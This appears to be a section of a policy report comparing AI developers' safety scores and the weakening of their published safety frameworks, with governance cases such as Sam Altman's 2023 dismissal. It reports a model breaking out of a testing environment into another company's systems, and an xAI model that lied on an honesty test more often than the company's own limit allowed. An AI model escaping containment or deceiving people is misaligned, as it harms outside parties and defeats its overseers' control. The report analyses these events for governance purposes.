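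OpenAI and Anthropic again lead, with an average of 2.47. The three developers whose founders control them directly or through a parent, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, average 1.33. But the best and worst of those three are 1.36 apart, more than the 1.14 between the two groups' averages. Google DeepMind's score is much closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's. An outsider who knew only that a developer had a controlling founder could not predict whether it scored near the top or the bottom.

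The three Chinese developers average 0.74. None has published its own safety framework, partly because they look to regulators for their rules. The index's reviewers had a summary of Chinese law to help them account for this. Mistral, the only European developer, came last, so low scores are not limited to one country or type of controller.

The most serious gaps appeared under every type of controller. None of the nine developers had run controlled trials of whether its current flagship model makes people better at causing harm. Almost none had independent experts review its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after staff had used the model widely for a period.

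### Public messages and conduct

The reviewers found that reassuring public messages were a poor guide to what developers did. They pointed to three with different controllers:

- At Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis speaks publicly about the dangers of AI, but the reviewers called the company "largely uncooperative on policy".
- OpenAI has called for institutions that could slow AI development when necessary. It also opposed SB 53, California's law on AI safety reporting, and changed its position on an Illinois bill within a month.
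- Musk personally supported SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, while xAI stayed silent on most questions of policy.

The obvious explanation for the gap at Google DeepMind is that Hassabis does not control Google, so a forecaster who relied on his statements would be relying on the wrong person. This cannot explain the gap at xAI, because Musk both speaks for the company and controls it.

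Written policies were not always reliable either. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy on protecting whistleblowers. The reviewers judged Meta's policy reasonable on paper but faulted the company for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies.

This is the judgement of a small panel, and nobody counted how often each company's statements came true. Still, it supports the argument that speeches are weak evidence of what a founder will do. Lobbying is better evidence of priorities because a company lobbies to change the rules it will have to follow.

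### Changes over three editions

The institute published earlier editions in summer and winter 2025, so readers can see how steady each developer's score has been. A developer's range is its highest score minus its lowest.

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 0.21 |
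| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 0.32 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The average range in scores is 0.12 for the two nonprofit-governed developers, 0.39 for the three founder-controlled ones and 0.58 for the two Chinese ones, which are open to state direction. DeepSeek also has a controlling founder, but the nonprofit-governed developers would still have the steadiest scores if it were moved to the founder-controlled group.

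Meta and xAI are both run and controlled by their founders, but Meta's score rose by 0.26 between the first and last editions while xAI's fell by 0.58. Their average hides most of this difference, falling only from 1.15 to 0.99. Zuckerberg and Musk kept control throughout, so an outsider could not have used the controller's identity to predict which company would improve. The reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after it reshuffled its AI leadership. A change in the people a founder appoints may therefore be a better signal of safety behaviour than the founder's voting control.

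The scores also allow a rough test of how much it helps to know the controller. Suppose three forecasters had tried to predict each developer's summer 2026 score from the winter 2025 edition:

| What the forecaster used | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| The average score of the other six developers | 0.85 |
| The average score of other developers with the same type of controller | 0.52 |
| The developer's own previous score | 0.23 |

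For a forecaster who has no record of a developer, knowing the type of controller reduces the error in predicting its safety score by more than a third. The developer's record is a much better predictor, as it was for American power plants and hospitals. The type of controller might still help a forecaster judge how far to trust the record. Predictions based on the previous score were off by an average of 0.02 for the nonprofit-governed developers, 0.27 for the founder-controlled ones and 0.40 for the Chinese ones.

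Seven developers are too few to draw firm conclusions from this pattern, and it may reflect how much each developer publishes rather than who controls the developer. One new document changes little for a developer that already publishes a lot, but a single disclosure could considerably change the grade of DeepSeek, which publishes much less about safety.

A steady score can also hide an important change. Anthropic's total moved by only 0.01 between winter 2025 and summer 2026, although the company weakened its promise to pause during that time. Someone could have used the index to predict the summer total very accurately and still been wrong to take the steady total as a sign that Anthropic would keep its promise.

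### How much the grades can bear

Small changes in index scores mean very little. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them lowered a developer from a B to a C, the developer's overall score would fall by 0.03. Anthropic's score has varied by only that much over three editions. In the institute's table, OpenAI's overall grade drops from C+ to C after a fall of the same size, but the grade is still a C+ in the accompanying text. The panel gained a new member between the last two editions, which could have moved scores by this much even if the companies had not changed.

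The Future of Life Institute also added two indicators for the summer 2026 edition, on serious safety incidents and on military use. Both count towards the grade for current harms, in which xAI received an F. Reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. Some of xAI's fall may therefore come from the new indicators.

Missing information probably lowered some scores. The institute sent every developer a survey of 35 questions, and five of the nine replied. Those five also had the highest scores, though the lowest of them, Z.ai, beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the first edition. Careful developers may be more willing to answer, but a reply also gives reviewers more to reward, and taking part in the survey is one of the indicators.

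The governance domain poses a particular problem for studying control because one of its four indicators is the company's legal structure. The Future of Life Institute (2025) gave reviewers a fact sheet that described OpenAI's nonprofit parent, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project in the late stages of developing human-level AI, and its plan, since abandoned, to end the nonprofit's control. A reviewer who thinks that trusts and nonprofits make companies safer will give a company a better grade for having one, so using that grade to show that such companies are safer would be circular.

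The effect is modest, however. Averaging the published letter grades puts Anthropic 0.60 points ahead of Google DeepMind. Leaving out the whole governance domain reduces that lead to 0.46 and cuts OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind from 0.15 to 0.12. The order of the top four does not change.

The institute also campaigns on the risks of AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed its own October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Developers that share its worries may score better for that reason. As a safeguard, the institute leaves the grading to the panel and publishes the evidence the panel saw. But it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed.

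Wang and colleagues had no such campaign, and they also ranked OpenAI and Anthropic above Google, and Google above Meta. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both comparisons relied heavily on documents the companies chose to publish, so a developer that was good at publishing but poor at safety could have scored well in both.

### Whether different structures lead to the same conduct

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, November 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about legal structure. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry. Lévesque compared Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic because they all claim to work for humanity's benefit but have different structures. OpenAI's structure has also changed, as its business had capped profits before it became a public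 benefit corporation.

Lévesque concluded that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. Her explanation centres on their dependence on investors. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025. It still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion.

*Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary published two weeks earlier, concludes more cautiously that structure alone does not force companies to live up to their missions. Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but also to give shareholders new ways to press for safety. She also thinks securities law will make companies more accountable for what they say.

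The index can be used to test her conclusion one practice at a time. The table shows the index reviewers' findings on the same three developers as of June 2026, with Google DeepMind representing Alphabet.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military work | Reversed its earlier ban, but kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Reversed its earlier ban | Reversed its earlier ban |
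| Trials of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm | None | None | None |
| Review of its safety tests | No independent audit | Strong outside testing, but it pays testers | No formal audit, and it pays testers |
| Check on executives | A designated safety officer, with outside reviews of risk reports | Leaders can override the safety advisers | Unclear who can halt a release without executives' consent |
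| Standing instructions to its models, and a description of how they should behave | Publishes both | Publishes only the description | Publishes neither |
| Whistleblower policy | Published | Published | Not published in full |
| Safety laws | Generally supportive | Shifting, and at times hostile | Largely uncooperative |

The first two rows support Lévesque's conclusion, and so does the fact that all three companies have weakened their promises to pause. The lower rows show clear differences, but only some of them match whether a company has nonprofit governance or founder control. On safety laws, OpenAI looks more like Google DeepMind than like Anthropic.

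The overall scores do not show Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind converging either. Anthropic led Google DeepMind by 0.88 in summer 2025, 0.59 that winter and 0.65 in summer 2026, while OpenAI led it by 0.34, 0.23 and 0.27. Both leads narrowed in 2025, when Google DeepMind improved, and then widened slightly. OpenAI scored higher in both editions after its October 2025 restructuring than it had in summer 2025.

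The lasting gap between developers could be consistent with Lévesque's conclusion because some safety practices cost much less than others. Publishing a whistleblower policy or a model's instructions costs little, so a controller who cares only a little about safety may agree to it, while one who cares less may not bother. Turning away military customers or holding back a finished model costs far more, and the companies behave more alike in these decisions, as the model of a pledge predicts. An index that counts many cheap practices could therefore show a steady gap between developers that would act the same way under severe financial pressure.

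Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract in early 2026 because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model. That refusal is hard to reconcile with Lévesque's broader claim that all three companies settle every conflict in favour of money. It does not contradict her narrower claim that structure alone does not force good conduct, because the refusal may have been due more to Anthropic's executives than to its trust.

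The July 2026 grades came before Anthropic's stock market listing, so later editions will provide a further test. If Lévesque is right about listings, Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind should shrink. But the founders gained their extra votes at the same time as the listing, so outsiders would have to work out whether the new shareholders or the founders' new power caused the change.

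## How published safety commitments have changed

A developer's AI Safety Index score can stay steady while its promises change, so successive versions of its safety framework are better evidence of whether those promises last. By July 2026, four developers with quite different controllers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or dropped commitments to stop development at stated danger thresholds, according to the index's reviewers, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

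The table lists the most important changes at these developers and at xAI.

| Date and developer | Controller then | Old rule | New rule | Reason offered | Announced? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024, Anthropic | A board chosen by the founders, investors and the trust | Loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency" | Loosen them if a rival is about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | A year's experience had shown a need for flexibility | Yes, but the clause was in a footnote |
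| February 2025, Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | Hold a model back, or take other precautions, if it nears a threshold before safeguards are ready | Following the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules | Safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers use them | Yes |
| February 2025, Meta | Zuckerberg | No framework | Stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of risk | The Seoul pledge | Yes |
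| April 2025, OpenAI | The nonprofit | Release only models whose risk, after safeguards, is medium or lower | Release more capable models with adequate safeguards, which OpenAI may relax if a rival's are weaker | Experience, faster releases and a changing industry | Yes |
| May 2025, Anthropic | As in October 2024 | Protect model weights from sophisticated insiders, except those working for a state | No need to protect them from any sophisticated insider | Anthropic called the revision minor | Yes, in its change log |
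| August 2025, xAI | Musk | A draft consisting largely of placeholders | Do not release a model that lies more than half the time on a test of honesty | The Seoul pledge | Yes, six months late |
| February 2026, Anthropic | As before, but with the trust newly entitled to elect four of seven directors | Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready, with an escape clause | Promise to delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards | If one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace | Yes, with a long explanation |
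| August 2026, OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Monitor the training runs and internal uses that OpenAI considers riskiest | Monitor all training and testing of its most capable models that involves tools, and revise the framework | A break-in by its own models, and a new model's hacking ability | Yes |

### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version on April 15, 2025. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires OpenAI to halt development of any model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. One such capability is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help.

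The second version also added the competitor-contingent clause, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions should give outsiders some warning, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

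Google DeepMind added a looser clause in February 2025. Under its framework, the safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Google's own adoption of them may depend on what other developers do. The clause lacks conditions like OpenAI's, so outsiders would find it harder to tell when Google was relying on it.

Meta's definition of risk has a similar effect. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches a threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta's model may no longer meet that condition, so the rival's release can reduce what Meta has to do even if the framework's text stays the same.

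### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. When a model became capable enough to need the next level, Anthropic had to have those safeguards ready or pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the policy's escape clause changed. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

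Anthropic was open about its smaller failures. In the October 2024 entry of its list of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It responded by improving how it tracked compliance and by relaxing the rule to require tests every six months instead of every three.

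On May 14, 2025, Anthropic lowered the requirements of its third level of security, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger that level's protections. Safety evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led that year's revision of the policy, defended the lower standard, arguing that stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

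In early February 2026, Anthropic's policy said that if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of that model pursuing harmful goals. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in a new version of the policy.

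### The February 2026 revision

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. More demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, became recommendations that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

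Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. Anthropic must then match their overall standard of safety, and delay until it does.

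OpenAI's clause starts from a strict rule and allows exceptions, whereas Anthropic's new policy starts from a looser rule and adds requirements. The difference matters because rivals' safeguards are hard to verify. Suppose that a developer's rivals have strong safeguards 40% of the time, and that the developer can prove whether they do in half of all cases. A strict rule that applies unless the developer can prove that its rivals' safeguards are weak would apply 70% of the time. One that applies only when it can prove that they are strong would apply 20% of the time.

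Anthropic introduced new disclosures to replace some of what it had withdrawn. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. It also sets non-binding goals in a published Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress towards them.

The revision also requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals pose similar dangers anyway. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. These powers could help the trustees learn of a danger in time. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so these powers are less secure than the trustees' right to elect directors.

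### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. First, capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Second, governments had moved slowly and put competitiveness ahead of safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that RAND's highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

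Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to reach. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

The company was blunter about competition in statements to the press. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping its own training would not help anyone.

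Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the revision to that pressure. The dispute may have affected the timing, but it is unlikely to have prompted the change, because Karnofsky had already been arguing for it for about a year.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He knows the policy unusually well. He also has a personal stake in the company's success because he is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders.

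Karnofsky mainly argues that the old promise made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

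He also thought Anthropic could not meet the higher standards in time. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross those thresholds within two years. Protecting those models from the most capable states would have meant pausing, potentially for years, or accepting restrictions with much the same effect.

He thought such a pause would have achieved little, because the evidence of danger was ambiguous and outsiders might have thought Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He also rejected the idea that developers were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer a joint pause but fears that the others will cheat. He argued that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

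Karnofsky still believed that public goals could change a company's behaviour, as long as they were difficult but achievable. The old policy had pushed many teams at Anthropic to work together on blocking attempts to misuse its models for weapons, and he doubted they would have done so well without it. But the more distant goals were so daunting that staff could only gamble on projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He compared this to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal best than when trying to break the world record.

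Karnofsky thought Anthropic should not wait to change the promise until it prevented a release, because a last-minute change would send a worse signal to other developers and the old rules were already distorting Anthropic's work every day.

### The critics' case

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the old policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of its promise to pause. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in such complaints, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. He also said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically.

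The policy stated when Anthropic would pause, but the critics' most important point for forecasting is that the company could rewrite it whenever its leaders decided that pausing was a bad idea. A pause therefore depended on whether the leaders still wanted one. Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules that are slow to change applies here, since a required two-year delay would have kept the old promise in force until 2028.

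Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. METR's Chris Painter welcomed the more open reporting of risks but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company accepts one small increase in danger after another.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, then became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. But they argued that Anthropic could have made other binding promises without giving up much, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it released very capable models. They also worried that other developers would weaken their own commitments without adopting the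 new reports.

Karnofsky's evidence about pressure on risk assessments is persuasive, partly because it is unflattering to his employer. But it doesn't show that dropping the promise was the only remedy. Anthropic could have asked an outside body to decide when a model had crossed a threshold, which would have taken the decision away from the people under pressure. The new policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

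The revision may have made Anthropic more predictable without making it safer. If the true chance of a pause was 10%, a forecaster who trusted the old promise and put the chance at 80% would average a Brier score of 0.58, where lower is better. A forecaster who put it at 10% after the revision would average 0.09. The forecast improves even if Anthropic's conduct stays the same, but the public loses whatever restraint the promise provided.

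### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Two events soon tested OpenAI's framework. In July 2026, its models broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a different model it had not yet released.

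The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, but some work on Astra continued under the new security rules.

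This kept the promise only if OpenAI had specified the safeguards before that work continued, and OpenAI also judged whether it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model within days, less than five weeks after the company's first warning.

The pause is still evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety. OpenAI accepted delays, and its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. But a two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than the years Karnofsky thought Anthropic might need, so *C* in the model of a pledge was modest. *P* was unusually high because OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing break-in.

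OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. The Financial Times had reported that in July the company broke up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Support for a joint slowdown

As developers withdrew promises to pause alone, several expressed support for slowing down together. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told an interviewer he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined it. Karnofsky wrote that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with dangerous models if an industry-wide pause looked possible. On September 14, Sam Altman called for government support to coordinate a slowdown treaty with China. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published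 on November 30, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Developers give up nothing by offering conditional support until others accept the condition, so the offer is weak evidence of what any of them would do, especially as neither Hassabis nor Altman controls his company. It could still be useful in cases like the earlier example, where two developers each keep a pledge only if they expect the other to, because public statements might help create that expectation. But if Karnofsky is right that some companies would exploit a pause, statements from the others won't be enough, and governments would need to enforce the slowdown.

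### Late and missing safety reports

A framework can also become ineffective if a developer ignores it or publishes the required reports late. Most of the following cases come from the Midas Project, a campaigning nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Gallagher describes several of them in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

xAI published only a draft framework, made up largely of placeholders, by the Seoul pledge's deadline of February 2025. The fuller version followed in August and barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. One score cannot show that xAI adjusted the model or the test to pass,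 but it is the kind of result that Fisman and Wang looked for in China's accident figures.

Google has been late with reports on its models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety document about three weeks later. A less clear case came on February 12, 2026, when Google updated its Deep Think system. The system's score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google has not confirmed this.

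OpenAI's disputes have been about what its rules mean. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

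The most serious allegation is that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow what they publish. To comply, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. It commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had not published tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 release or GPT-6 Astra.

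OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control. Anyone can easily check that the tiers are missing, so the facts support the Midas Project's claim better than they support OpenAI's general answer. It is up to the authorities to decide whether the omission was illegal. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is too small to affect many decisions at a company of OpenAI's size.

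SB 53 may also have encouraged developers to separate their detailed promises from their enforceable ones. Just before it took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework that Gallagher describes as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the law did have this effect, it made some promises more credible, but not the ones that would be hardest to keep.

### Commitments before and after changes of control

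If whoever controls a developer determines what it promises, its safety commitments should change soon after control does. The table compares commitments before and after four events.

| Event | Did the controller change? | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI gives up its benefit-corporation status, May 2024 | No, Musk remained in control | No safety framework | Signed the Seoul pledge that month; published a draft nine months later |
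| OpenAI restructures, October 2025 | No, the nonprofit still appoints the directors | Added its competitor-contingent clause six months earlier | Published a second framework in May 2026; paused some training that August |
| SpaceX acquires xAI, February 2026 | No, Musk remained in control | Released a model that exceeded its own limit | Did not answer the next AI Safety Index survey |
| Anthropic's trust gains the right to elect four of seven directors, February 2026 | Partly, because the mission guardians gained power | A promise to pause, with an escape clause | Withdrew the promise that month |

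The first three events changed a company's legal form or parent but not who ultimately controlled it, so they are a weak test of whether control matters. They do show that commitments can change substantially under the same controller. Five of the eight changes in the earlier table loosened a rule. One was at Google and one at OpenAI, and Google's founders and OpenAI's nonprofit had the same power before and after those changes. The other three were at Anthropic, where the trust's power had been growing since 2023. If mission guardians protect commitments, Anthropic's commitments should have become stronger over that period. Anthropic's founders gained their extra votes in November 2026, too recently to show any effect.

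Government deadlines explain the timing of new frameworks much better than who controls the developer does. Google published its first framework days before the Seoul summit in May 2024. Meta, Google and xAI published or updated theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit in February 2025. California's SB 53 prompted more documents.

Developers tended to loosen rules when their own models were about to make those rules burdensome, as Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts. Anthropic removed its requirement on insiders eight days before releasing the first model that needed that level of security, and dropped a research threshold two weeks after admitting that it was hard to rule out. OpenAI added the clause that depends on what competitors do the day before it released o3, then its most capable reasoning model. Some of this could be coincidence, because the leading developers release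 models so often that almost any change will fall close to a release. The evidence is stronger for Anthropic, which connected the changes to approaching thresholds in its own statements.

### Competition and the controller

One reading of this history is that competition affects safety commitments more than control of the developer does. Developers controlled by founders, a nonprofit and a trust all made their promises depend on what rivals do, and gave similar reasons. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard safety policies "once they become inconvenient", according to Gallagher. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Their prediction did not depend on who elected the directors, and it was largely right about pause commitments.

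The other reading is that who controls a developer still affects how far it retreats from its commitments and how openly it does so. OpenAI and Anthropic published frameworks in 2023, before any summit required them, whereas the founder-controlled developers waited until a government deadline was close. Anthropic explained its retreat at length and listed the changes. OpenAI must make a public admission before it can use its clause, while Google's clause has no such requirement. xAI exceeded its own limit within a week of publishing it.

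The second reading has weaker support, because developers with different controllers also have different people and business models. Anthropic and OpenAI specialise in AI and had more reason to publish early. Karnofsky's long public defence of the revision may have more to do with him than with the trust. OpenAI's response to the Midas Project was no more informative than Google's, even though a nonprofit controls OpenAI. A developer that is open about a change can also weaken its commitments as much as one that hides it.

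The two readings are compatible if they apply to different promises. Competition better predicts whether a developer will keep a promise to pause for months or years, while who controls the developer may matter more for promises that are easier to keep, such as publishing test results, explaining changes or accepting a short delay. A forecaster in early 2026 could reasonably have expected that neither Anthropic nor xAI would pause unilaterally for long, and that Anthropic would disclose much more about its reasons.

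## Cases in which control of an AI developer was tested

Open fights over control of an AI developer are rare, while changes to developers' safety frameworks are common enough for outsiders to compare. Most known fights have involved OpenAI, where a nonprofit controls a business that depends on investors' money. In each case, somebody tried to use a legal power or resisted one, so outsiders could see whether the power worked.

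### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and the board's legal duty was to the charity's purpose. Investors could buy stakes only in the for-profit companies below it and could not elect a director. Their profits were capped at up to 100 times their investment, a loose limit that would have let Microsoft earn up to $1.3 trillion on the $13 billion it had invested. The board had much firmer control over the chief executive, because it could dismiss him without asking investors or staff.

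On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" in his communications with it. By November 19, talks about his return had stalled over the board's future role. The next day, some 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened that, unless the directors resigned, they would leave for Microsoft, which promised them all jobs. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

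Investors added to the pressure, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*. Some began to withdraw from a deal that would have let employees sell their shares, and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, was central to the negotiations. Altman had once acknowledged that losing access to Microsoft's servers would paralyse OpenAI.

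OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it reinstated him because it might otherwise have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

The crisis changed who oversaw safety. Most of the new directors came from senior posts in government and the technology industry. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left the company. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused it of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". That month, the board created the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI (2024) named Altman, whom the old board had dismissed six months earlier, as one of the four directors who would lead it. His role included helping to review the safety of his own decisions. Kolter now chairs the committee.

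### Whether safety was the cause

The board's public statement was about honesty and did not mention a dangerous model. The later independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had led to the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the aim was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

These accounts may be compatible. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive. If they stop trusting him, they can't oversee safety properly, even if they have no complaint about any particular model.

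If safety was not the immediate cause, the crisis did not show how employees would respond to a board dismissing a chief executive for releasing a dangerous model. Staff would have a better reason to support a board that published an alarming test result than they had to support this one, which issued a brief statement about candour.

### Employees and suppliers with a share in the profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a more general explanation of the board's defeat. Hart and Zingales had blamed shareholders for companies' drift towards amoral conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders, but the article argues that they left themselves open to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who are hard to replace and have a large stake in the company's future profits.

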